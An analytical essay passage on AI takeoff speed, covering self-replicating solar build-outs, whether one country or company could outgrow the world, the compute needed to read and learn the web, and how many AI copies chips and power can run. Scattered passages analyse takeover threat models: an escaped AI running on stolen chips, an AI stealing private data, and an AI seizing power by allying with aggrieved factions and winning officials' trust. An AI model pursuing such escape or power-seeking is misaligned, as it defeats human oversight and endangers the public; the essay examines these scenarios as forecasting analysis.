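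The most extreme estimate is for solar power. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder designs a system to reproduce itself as quickly as possible. Its panels are plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, which robots unroll and staple to the ground. The panels last one year, compared with about 25 for today's, because building for decades is pointless in an economy growing this fast.

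With batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, each watt of steady supply takes about 900,000 joules to build. One watt delivers 86,400 joules a day, so the system produces that much energy in about ten days. Once Binder adds the energy for the factories and the time needed to build everything, the shortest possible doubling time for this design is 16 days. For his other designs, it ranges from nine to 23 days.

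This assumes abundant robot labor and decades of engineering progress. The panels use thin perovskite solar cells, which nobody yet produces on a large scale. The batteries' catalyst must last a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and cesium would also run out when the system reached five or six times the world's present power supply. Seawater contains more iodine, however, and other designs might avoid cesium.

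Binder's result is a limit on growth from energy alone. It shows that power supply need not stop an economy from doubling in weeks, but not that an economy could actually do so. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be slower, because they have longer supply chains. These industries are nowhere near such speeds today:

| | Recent pace | Estimate with abundant AI and robot labor |
|---|---|---|
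| Whole economy | doubles in about 30 years | doubles in about 1 year with present methods |
| World's robots | last doubling took 6 years | double in about 1 year at first, perhaps in days or weeks eventually |
| Energy payback of solar power | about 1 year for silicon panels | about 10 days for Binder's design |
| Building an ordinary factory | usually 1 to 2 years; 168 days for Tesla's in Shanghai | 3 to 6 months |
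| Building a chip factory | 2.5 to 6.5 years | disputed |

One reader of Binder's series expected chip factories to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for slow construction by building more capacity. This is possible in principle, but it would require a huge amount of construction. If a factory takes two and a half years to build, doubling chip production every year requires between four and five factories under construction for every one in operation. If a factory takes six and a half years, it requires about 90. Chip production could double yearly only if AI greatly shortened construction or got much more out of existing factories.

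The leader also has to turn its designs into weapons. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI could cut the pace of military innovation from decades to weeks, but only for a country with enough laboratories, test ranges and flexible factories. If an AI designed a superb missile, production might still be delayed until an assembly line was rebuilt. The AI would also need reports from the battlefield. The P-51 Mustang became an outstanding fighter in the Second World War only after pilots complained about its range and performance at altitude and engineers replaced its engine with a different one. Lavelle recommends building large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons now, so that the production lines exist when better designs arrive.

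If this argument is right, the country with the best AI might lose to one with slightly worse AI and more factories. That is a problem for the example of the United States, whose share of world manufacturing is smaller than its share of total world output, while China manufactures more than any other country. Binder thinks an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. That would eventually ease the shortage of skilled manual workers, but it wouldn't provide the first factories.

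### Objections to the industrial route

Some jobs may be hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which tasks depend on one another, so the slowest-improving tasks hold back everything else. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. Retraining that many people would take time. But if the United States increased its output 20-fold in a little over four years while other countries doubled theirs every 20 years, it would have about 85% of world output.

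Forethought's greatest doubt is about how technology spreads. Followers can copy what a leader has to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. How much this matters depends on how quickly followers can copy. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before improvements in technology double their growth rate. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the leader's first three take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years, the leader has 512 times as many robots as it started with.

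A follower that began with the same number two years later, and learned only from its own production, would have about 11 times as many as it started with. The leader would be 45 times as large as the follower. If the follower could instead copy every improvement immediately, it would have grown as fast as the leader since it began, and the leader would be only four times as large.

There are good reasons to expect copying. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, whose staff would then build advanced robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. Kokotajlo expects that spies couldn't keep up with faster progress, but even then a buyer could take a robot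 apart to copy it.

The US government could forbid such sales, but it would give up a lot of income and might lose customers to China. Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, most likely by a democratic bloc extending today's export controls on chips, or by a small group that had seized power. It concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it tried hard enough, but is unsure whether any would.

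The leader might not need to stay ahead in technology indefinitely. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that had 90% of world output when space industry became practical could claim most of the rest. Followers might later match its technology but would find the resources taken. If countries could claim space resources only in proportion to their output, the leader's existing lead would become permanent but would not widen.

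Trade is another problem, since no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chip production, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an isolated United States would have to reinvent them. Forethought answers that if a complete break cut everyone's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. But the leader might lose more than the others. If it started with 55% and its output fell to a third while the others' fell only to a half, its share would drop to 45%, and the others would be on course to outgrow it. Forethought considers a gradual separation more likely, because the leader could replace foreign suppliers one at a time while its output kept rising.

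A bloc would find it easier to be self-sufficient than a single country would, but its members might distrust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to start. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them. A single country already has a government to stop such splits.

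A single company would have fewer coordination problems, but it would start with far less capital. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake everyone else within nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, it would take almost nine years, during which it would have to keep its monopoly and prevent a government takeover. Forethought at first bet against such fast growth, but later judged it more plausible for a company that had already been through a software intelligence explosion.

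Rivals could also start their own build-out, withhold supplies or attack before the leader's advantage became decisive. They would have years to notice the leader's expansion, because the first doubling is slow and new factories and power lines are much harder to hide than software. Attempts to agree on a slower pace might still fail. Binder argues that any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer within a few years, and that somebody would give in to the temptation.

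Sytsma tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own and then restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies. With an intelligence explosion under way, even the strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases. Acting earlier raised this to about 25%. Without an intelligence explosion, the strongest restrictions prevented the gap in 93% of cases, even when the follower waited.

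The follower can only do this if it controls something the leader needs. The United States and its allies now control the most advanced chips, and they are using export controls to hold China back. For leverage, China would have to rely on other supplies, such as the rare-earth metals it refines for much of the world. That leverage would shrink each year if the leader were using robots to build its own refineries.

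## How much storage, computing and time it takes to absorb the world's knowledge

To run refineries or recruit allies, an AI would need to know a great deal, much of which people have already written down. Luuk counts whatever an AI can read as part of its starting knowledge, but the AI would still have to learn it. The time this takes affects takeoff speed and is easier to estimate than most quantities in this debate.

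An AI can store a document, which takes disk space. It can read the document, which takes computing, and use the contents for its current task. It can also learn from the document by adjusting its parameters, so that it still knows the contents when the document is gone. Storing text is very cheap, and learning it takes about three times as much computing as reading it.

### How much there is to read

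The most careful estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). It starts with Google's search index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. When the paper allows for uncertainty in each input, its middle estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

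Search engines miss most of what people write on closed platforms such as Facebook. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 3,100 trillion tokens, based on the number of internet users and how much each of them writes.

Pictures and video are harder to count because a picture has no obvious length in tokens. At 30 tokens for each photograph or second of video, the estimates are 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The 30-token figure is a compromise between about three tokens, which is one estimate of the information in an image, and the hundreds that image-reading software often uses.

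The paper's figure of 100 trillion tokens for video looks too low given its own assumptions. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, so ten years of uploads at 30 tokens a second comes to 300 trillion tokens. If YouTube has 7% of all online video, as the paper assumes, the total is about 4,000 trillion.

### Reading and learning 100 trillion tokens

Suppose an AI takes in 100 trillion tokens of text. That is a reasonable estimate for the useful part of the indexed web, since Villalobos and colleagues think only 10% to 40% of the indexed web is good enough for training. At four bytes per token, that is 400 terabytes, which fits on 14 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Reading it all from the drives would take about a day and a half. Ten years of YouTube would take up several thousand times as much space, but a large company could still store it.

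The computing depends on the size of the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the ones in use are called active parameters. Suppose there are a trillion of them. To read a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter, so

reading = 2 × 10^12 parameters × 10^14 tokens = 2 × 10^26 FLOP

To learn from the token, the model also has to work backward from its errors and decide how to adjust each parameter. This takes about four more operations, which makes six in total:

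training = 6 × 10^12 parameters × 10^14 tokens = 6 × 10^26 FLOP

A data center that sustains 10^20 FLOP per second would finish the reading in 23 days and the training in 69. Chips typically reach around 40% of their rated speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data, so the data center would need about 250,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws 350 megawatts. The reading then takes about 190 gigawatt-hours, which a large nuclear reactor generates in eight days, and the training takes about 580, which the reactor generates in 24 days.

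A person reading 250 words a minute without ever sleeping would need about 600,000 years.

The times for other bodies of material follow in proportion, if the model and the data center stay the same:

| Material | Tokens | Time to read | Time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 trillion | 23 days | 69 days |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 30 days | 90 days |
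| Images | 300 trillion | 69 days | 7 months |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 4 months | almost 1 year |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| All text on the internet | 3,100 trillion | 2 years | 6 years |

An AI could greatly shorten this time by reading selectively. A small model with 10 billion active parameters could skim the 100 trillion tokens in less than six hours and pick out the best 1%, which the large model could then read in another six hours.

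An AI in hiding would take much longer. On 1,000 stolen chips, the reading would take 16 years and the training almost 50, so the AI would have to rely on what it knew when it escaped and whatever it could look up.

The training times in the table are probably too short for the larger stocks, because developers with more text usually train a larger model. A common rule is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best result for a given amount of computing. By this rule, 400 trillion tokens require a model with 20 trillion parameters, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training it would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The same data center would need 16 years to do this. Under the rule, four times as much text takes 16 times as much computing, because the model also has to be four times as large. The worked example instead uses 100 tokens per parameter. Many developers make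 a similar choice, because a smaller model takes less computing to run once trained.

### What developers spend in practice

The example is within the range of real training runs. The highest estimate so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database of AI models. That is about 1.5 times the training compute in the example.

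In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that he credits better algorithms for many of the recent gains. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the announcement, quotes Anthropic as writing that many models used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov reasonably cautioned in reply that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

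With 10^26 FLOP, a model with a trillion active parameters can train on 17 trillion tokens, about 3% of the indexed web. A model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's guess for some versions of Claude Opus, can train on 37 trillion tokens, or 7%. So some of the best models of 2026 have probably learned from only a small part of the available text. They can still do advanced mathematics, presumably because much of the rest is repetitive, trivial or wrong.

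Language models learn from text first, and their abilities come largely from that learning. A superintelligence built this way would already know most of the public record when its developers switched it on, whereas a machine that became intelligent before reading everything would have its takeoff delayed by 69 days of study. Its rivals would know the public record too, if their developers had trained them on the same web pages. Public knowledge therefore neither slows a takeoff much nor gives anyone a lead.

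### How much fits into a model

A model trained on a text doesn't necessarily remember it word for word. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the usual score for this stage of training as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. A model has a limited number of parameters, and researchers have measured how much information each parameter can hold.

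In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They trained models on biographies of made-up people, so the models could get the details only from that training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes a later version of this test, in which each person's details amount to about 47.6 bits, enough to pick out one combination from some 200 trillion. The details of a million such people amount to 47.6 million bits. If the smallest model that can recall them all has 24 million parameters, it stores about 2 bits per parameter.

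Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used random data, which has no patterns, so a model can reproduce it only by memorizing it. They also found that models memorize until they are full and then begin to generalize. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to models a thousand times larger is partly guesswork.

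Newer work hasn't changed the range much. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports about 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of parameters that developers add to a finished model to teach it something new. The figure is a lower bound because the training was short.

Better algorithms don't seem to help a model store more facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked models 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as when a particular institution was founded. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, to within the accuracy of the test. Reasoning is different, and Li accepts another group's finding that the model size needed for a given level of skill halves about every three and a half months.

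He uses information theory to explain the contrast. If a founding year could be any of about 500, it takes 9 bits to specify, and a model can't work it out from other facts, however capable it is. A method for solving equations, though, is short and covers countless cases. An AI that only needs to reason can therefore discard most of what it reads, but one that needs particular names, dates and addresses must store them.

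The model in the example would have to discard most of the text. Li found that a model's total parameters predict its knowledge better than its active ones do, so suppose this model has 8 trillion in total, which is within the wide range he gives for the largest commercial models. At 2 to 3.6 bits each, its parameters hold between 2 and 3.6 terabytes. The text takes up 400 terabytes, or perhaps 40 after very good compression. The model has room for between a twentieth and a tenth of the compressed text, and would need roughly 90 to 160 trillion parameters to hold all of it.

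An AI could try to redesign itself to hold more knowledge in each parameter, but the number of bits used to store the parameter sets a limit. A parameter stored as an 8-bit number can't hold more than 8 bits of information under any algorithm.

Models also store rare facts less efficiently. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, the model stored 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the finished model, as developers do to save memory, can also remove some of its knowledge. Storing each parameter in 8 bits does almost no harm, but using 4 bits cuts the capacity to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

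Most obscure facts appear on the web only once or twice. If the AI trained on all 100 trillion tokens 100 times to store those facts in its parameters, training would take 19 years rather than 69 days. It could save time by repeating only the facts it needed, but it would have to identify them in advance.

### Looking things up

An AI can leave rare facts on disk and retrieve them when needed. It searches an index, fetches a few passages and reads them before answering. This works well for facts that models tend to get wrong from memory, and it provides the exact wording, which matters for contracts and computer code.

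Looking up a passage causes little delay. A hard drive takes about a hundredth of a second to reach a given passage, and a solid-state drive perhaps a hundredth of that. A model running on 64 chips takes about 0.08 seconds to read a passage of 1,000 tokens. A thousand lookups, each depending on the result of the last, would take a minute and a half, plus the AI's thinking time between them.

A document of a million tokens would take the same 64 chips over a minute to process, even if the work grew only in proportion to the document's length. In many models the work grows faster than that, because the model compares every token with every other. Epoch AI measured how long four models from OpenAI and Anthropic took to produce the first word of an answer. The wait grew almost in proportion to the length of the input for the Claude models, but faster than proportionally for the GPT models.

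The AI could keep the text in fast memory instead of on disk, but that would be wasteful. According to a forum estimate in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, one of Google's large groups of linked AI chips has 50 terabytes of fast memory. The 400 terabytes of text would fill eight such groups, which could otherwise be running models.

A harder problem is knowing what to look up. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. One set of medical papers described what was wrong with the patients' blood, and another described how fish oil changes blood, but the two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. A system that only answers queries would have found either set immediately but might never have connected them. Training a system on both sets makes the connection more likely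 but doesn't guarantee it. A superintelligence would presumably combine training with lookup, keeping general understanding in its parameters and details on disk.

### What the web leaves out

Much knowledge is stored on computers but isn't on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that messaging apps hold around a quadrillion tokens, about twice as many as the indexed web, and that people may send several hundred trillion tokens of original email each year. Training on this material would seriously violate privacy, and because different companies control it, an AI willing to steal it would need to break into many separate systems. Trade secrets are also held privately, but they are usually short. A chemical recipe might fill ten pages, which an AI could read in a second or so once it got past the company's security.

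Other knowledge was never written down. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, but it had kept few records of how its staff had made it decades earlier, and many of them had retired. When engineers rebuilt the process from the records they had, the product came out wrong. After years of work they discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which a modern cleaning step removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even an AI with every document in the American archives would have had to discover this by experiment, though it might have needed fewer attempts.

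Like Luuk, the forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, by a computational neuroscientist, argues that intelligence can't make up for missing knowledge. It concludes that AI is limited by what people have recorded. The essay adds that even if everyone on Earth wore a camera and a microphone, an AI that already had our books would gain little from the recordings, though it might get a bit better at gossip or at understanding emotions.

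A commenter pointed out that people learn from far fewer examples than language models do, which means that much better learning methods must be possible. The essay's author replied that evolution may have done part of the brain's learning in advance. That could be true, but an AI can also start from what earlier models learned, so the reply doesn't show that AI will always need as many examples as it does now.

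The essay dismisses gossip too quickly. An AI trying to gain power as Cortés did, by allying with an aggrieved faction, would benefit from knowing who resents whom, who owes money and which general no longer trusts the president. People mostly talk about such things rather than publish them. If eight billion people each speak 15,000 words a day, they produce about 150 trillion tokens daily, more than the entire worked example. The large model would need 35 days to read one day's conversation, so even an AI with access to all of it would have to select which conversations to read.

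### Whether political skill takes decades

In 2014 a member of Katja Grace's reading group with the username TRIZ-Ingenieur argued that an AI would be slow to learn how to influence people. He imagined a hedge fund that secretly builds an AI to hack, trade and read business documents. The fund's competitors notice as soon as it begins to outperform them, and investigators arrive before the AI has learned to handle politicians or the public. He thought that books are of little help in learning this, and that a human needs at least 30 years of learning to run a government.

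When another member, Lumifer, laughed at the figure, TRIZ-Ingenieur collected the ages of 155 government leaders from five countries. They first took office at an average age of 54.3. Only one was under 30, William Pitt the Younger, who became British prime minister in 1783 at 24.

Lumifer replied that these data show what typically happens, not what a person can do, and that one counterexample, which Pitt provides, is enough to refute a claim about capability. The ages also reflect how long it takes to win other people's trust and rise through a party, as TRIZ-Ingenieur partly acknowledged when he predicted that company heads would be younger.

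A stronger reply is that an AI doesn't have to learn from one life, because its copies can each gain different experience and then share it. A politician who has ten serious conversations a day for 30 years has about 110,000 of them. A million copies of an AI, each holding one half-hour conversation at the same time, would have nine times as many in half an hour, though whether the available chips could run a million copies is a separate question. People already converse with AI models on a larger scale than this. OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, roughly what 600 people say in 30 years.

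Sharing the results would also be quick. If each conversation is 5,000 tokens long, a million of them would total 5 billion tokens, and the data center in the example could train the model on them in five minutes. If the model needed 1,000 passes over each conversation to retain the details, training would take three and a half days. The copies could also save names and other details in a shared file.

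*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* accepts that copies of an AI could pool what they learn, but objects that each copy still has to wait for its own actions to play out in the real world. This is right, though the wait is far longer for some lessons than others. A copy finds out within minutes whether a joke worked or an argument persuaded someone, but finding out whether an ally will stay loyal after losing an election takes years, even for a million copies that all start today. The AI could learn from the thousands of such cases in history books, but those don't cover the particular people it has to deal with.

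A million copies of a superintelligence could not win a general's trust a million times faster than one copy. The general has only so many hours in the day, and he may want to see how his new adviser behaves in a crisis before he relies on it.

TRIZ-Ingenieur wondered whether people could slow an AI down by hiding the knowledge it would need to rule the world. This wouldn't work for general knowledge of politics and persuasion, which libraries already hold. Hiding details such as the layout of a command center or the private weaknesses of officials makes more sense, because an AI can't work them out by reasoning and they change often enough that old copies go out of date.

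### Which steps could slow a takeoff

More computing would shorten some of these steps and leave others alone. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the record will be 32 times as high in about three years. The table shows what a 32-fold increase would do:

| Step | At 10^20 FLOP per second | With 32 times the computing |
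|---|---|---|
| Read 100 trillion tokens | 23 days | 17 hours |
| Train on them once | 69 days | 2 days |
| Pool a million conversations, seen once | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Rediscover a lost manufacturing process | months to years | still limited by the tests |
| Gain the trust of a particular person | weeks to years | about the same |

Better algorithms would further shorten the times in the first rows. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. They also expect that AI developers could get past a shortage of text fairly smoothly by letting models learn from their own actions, in simulations and in the real world. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably have to learn from the real world to know more about it than people do.

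Simulations can run as fast as the chips allow, but they contain only what their designers knew to include. No simulation written in 2000 would have included the impurity in Fogbank. The AI has to learn such things by acting in the physical world and waiting for the results, often for months or years.

This slower learning could also give one rival a lead. Two rivals can train on the same web pages in the same month, but if only one has spent the past two years running factories or advising ministers, the other can't download that experience unless it steals the model that has it.

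## How many copies of an AI the available chips and electricity can run

A million copies of an AI could gain experience much faster than any politician, but they would need chips to run on. The argument on Cold Takes that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity also depends on the number of AIs. Processing power, memory and electricity limit that number, and memory usually runs out before processing power does.

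### What one copy needs

According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 probably has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token it reads or writes takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. To match that pace, GPT-5 would need about 1 trillion to 5 trillion FLOP per second. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP per second that reached 40% of its rated speed could run about 80 to 480 copies at that pace, if calculation speed were the only limit.

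Memory limits how many copies a set of chips can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, more than twice what one chip can hold, but all the copies on the rack can share them. Each copy also needs memory for its own working context, the intermediate results that the model saves for every token of its current task to avoid recalculating them. These take up about 35 kilobytes per token, almost 9,000 times as much as the text itself.

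A copy with 8,000 tokens of context, about 20 pages, needs 280 megabytes of memory. With 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, it needs 4.5 gigabytes. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so it has room for 46,000 copies with 20 pages of context each, but only 2,900 with a novel's length each. Kimi compresses its context heavily, and other models may need more memory per copy.

The rack also has to move all this data from memory to the processors. For each new token, it reads the parameters once for all the copies and then reads every copy's own context. Under ideal conditions this gives

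time per token = 0.87 milliseconds + 0.0005 milliseconds × number of copies

When a rack runs 100 copies, each can write about 1,090 tokens a second. With 800 copies, each slows to about 790, but the rack's total output rises almost sixfold because many more copies share each reading of the parameters. Beyond about 870 copies, calculation limits the rack's speed, and adding copies no longer raises the total. Real racks produce less than this. Epoch AI cut its estimate of a rack's output from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000 after comparing its model with 111 test runs published by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

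The owner of a rack can therefore run either many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the highest speed available at each cost per token, accounting for network delays between chips, which limit the speed an owner can buy. Epoch AI estimates from the SemiAnalysis runs that each step has a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, which allows at most 200 steps a second. A small helper model can draft several tokens for the large one to check together, so each step might yield three tokens. That would make 600 tokens a second, or about 70 times human thinking speed.

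To run at 10,000 times human speed, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares give, an AI would have to produce a token every 12 microseconds. Transistors are fast enough for that, but the chips would have to exchange data hundreds of times faster than they do in these racks. Adding more ordinary chips can't narrow this gap, though chips designed for speed can close some of it.

Long contexts reduce the number of copies much more than one might expect. Epoch AI estimated how much the 3.4 million newest NVIDIA chips in use at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could write with a model like Kimi. The last column assumes that each copy writes 30 tokens a second:

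| Context for each request | Total output, tokens per second | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 200 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 60 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 5 |

NVIDIA reports a similar result from a test of coding agents, which are AIs that carry out long tasks by themselves. One of its GB300 chips could run 57.5 agents at 30 tokens a second, using the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro and contexts averaging about 27,000 tokens.

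Agents also use far more tokens than people who chat with a model. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while humans used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were material they had already read, which a data center has to keep in memory or process again.

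### A one-gigawatt site

A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can power about 700,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon data center that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of about 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The data center cost around $35 billion.

The number of workers such a site could run depends almost entirely on how many chips each copy needs:

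| Chips per copy | Copies running at once | Full-time workers with the same weekly hours | Power per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70,000 | 290,000 | 14 kilowatts |
| 1 | 700,000 | 2.9 million | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 1/100 | 70 million | 290 million | 14 watts |

The third column is larger than the second because a copy can work 168 hours a week, while a person typically works 40. The third column is based on the assumption that each copy does as much in an hour as a person does.

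Efficient open models are now close to the bottom row. If all 700,000 chips ran 57.5 agents each, the site would run about 40 million agents. That is somewhat too high, because a GB300 probably draws closer to 2 kilowatts than 1.4 once its share of the rack and cooling is included. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the site would hold 500,000 chips and run about 29 million agents. The older H200 ran only 1.4 agents per chip in NVIDIA's test, so 700,000 of them would run about a million. The number of agents a gigawatt can support therefore depends heavily on how recent the chips are.

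The best models need more hardware per agent. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which implies about 33 million GB300 chips. With the most capable models, the range is 33 million to 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. That is one to five agents per chip, so a one-gigawatt site would run between half a million and a few million agents.

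A superintelligence might need ten chips per copy, or a thousand. It could be a much larger model, or it might need an enormous context to keep track of a complicated plan. Its owner might also run it at high speed, so the same hardware would run fewer copies. The *Compute Forecast* published with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about the near future, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would have a million superintelligent copies thinking at 50 times human speed, using only 6% of its computing power. This projection assumed that better algorithms would first bring large gains in efficiency.

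One running copy doesn't necessarily do as much work as one person. At 30 tokens a second, an agent writes almost four times as fast as a person thinks. But in tests by the evaluation group METR, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour. At that speed, each such task would take an agent between 55 minutes and nine hours.

Epoch AI used both comparisons to estimate how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace in late 2025, on the tasks AI could already do. GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a token of GPT-5's output were worth as much as a token of human thought, that output would match the work of 80 million people working eight-hour days. The software tests gave 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

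Even the top row of the table represents a lot of labor. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system should outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, and do so about ten times as fast. Thirty thousand experts would do 300,000 years of work in ten years. If each copy were as good as an expert, a gigawatt site could supply that many working hours in about a year with ten chips per copy, or in five weeks with one. The site would meet this standard only if the copies could divide the problem among themselves, which is easier for checking a million lines of code than for finding one deep idea. Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, although a large organization of copies might be more intelligent.

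### The world's supply

The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, much of which runs websites, company databases and other ordinary computing. If all 55 gigawatts went to AI at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would power 39 million chips. Those chips could run 3.9 million copies of an AI if each copy needed ten chips, 39 million if each needed one, or 3.9 billion if each needed a hundredth of a chip.

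Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025, many of them older and weaker than the GB300. The 33 million GB300s implied by Li and Bye's estimate would draw about 66 gigawatts at 2 kilowatts each. That is more than all the world's data centers used on average in 2025, so some of these chips may sit idle until more power is available.

The International Energy Agency projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts, under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding growth back. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the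 grids can now support, and developers won't build all of them.

The number of AI copies that the available chips can run has been growing much faster than the electricity supply. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that over one recent year, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more memory and move data faster, which raises their capacity to run agents with long contexts more than it raises the number of operations they can perform.

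These trends can't all continue without very large gains in efficiency. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model like Kimi to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would multiply it by about 450 in five years. Data centers' electricity use would only double over the same period. AI's share of that electricity will rise, but most of the increase in capacity would still have to come from getting more tokens out of each watt. In NVIDIA's test, the GB300 ran about 24 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, so efficiency can improve quickly. But part of that was a one-time gain from linking 72 chips closely together and using more compact numbers, which the industry can't repeat every two years.

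Memory and packaging limit how fast manufacturers can make new chips. An AI processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a specialized factory has to join them into one package. Epoch AI found that four chip designers, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, took more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the advanced packaging in 2025. They therefore can't get much more by outbidding other buyers. Memory makers can switch factories from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind, and this switching made phones, cars and game consoles more expensive to make in 2025. Once they have switched the factories they can, the industry has to build new ones to increase supply further.

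A superintelligence could ease some of these shortages by designing chips that need less memory, or models that use existing chips more efficiently. But it could not produce a new memory factory or transmission line by thinking alone, so for the first months after it appeared, it would probably have to work with about as many chips as the world already had.

### How far away the physical limits are

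The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a mind can run on very little power. A gigawatt could power 50 million brains. All the brains on Earth use about 165 gigawatts, three times the average power use of all data centers combined in 2025.

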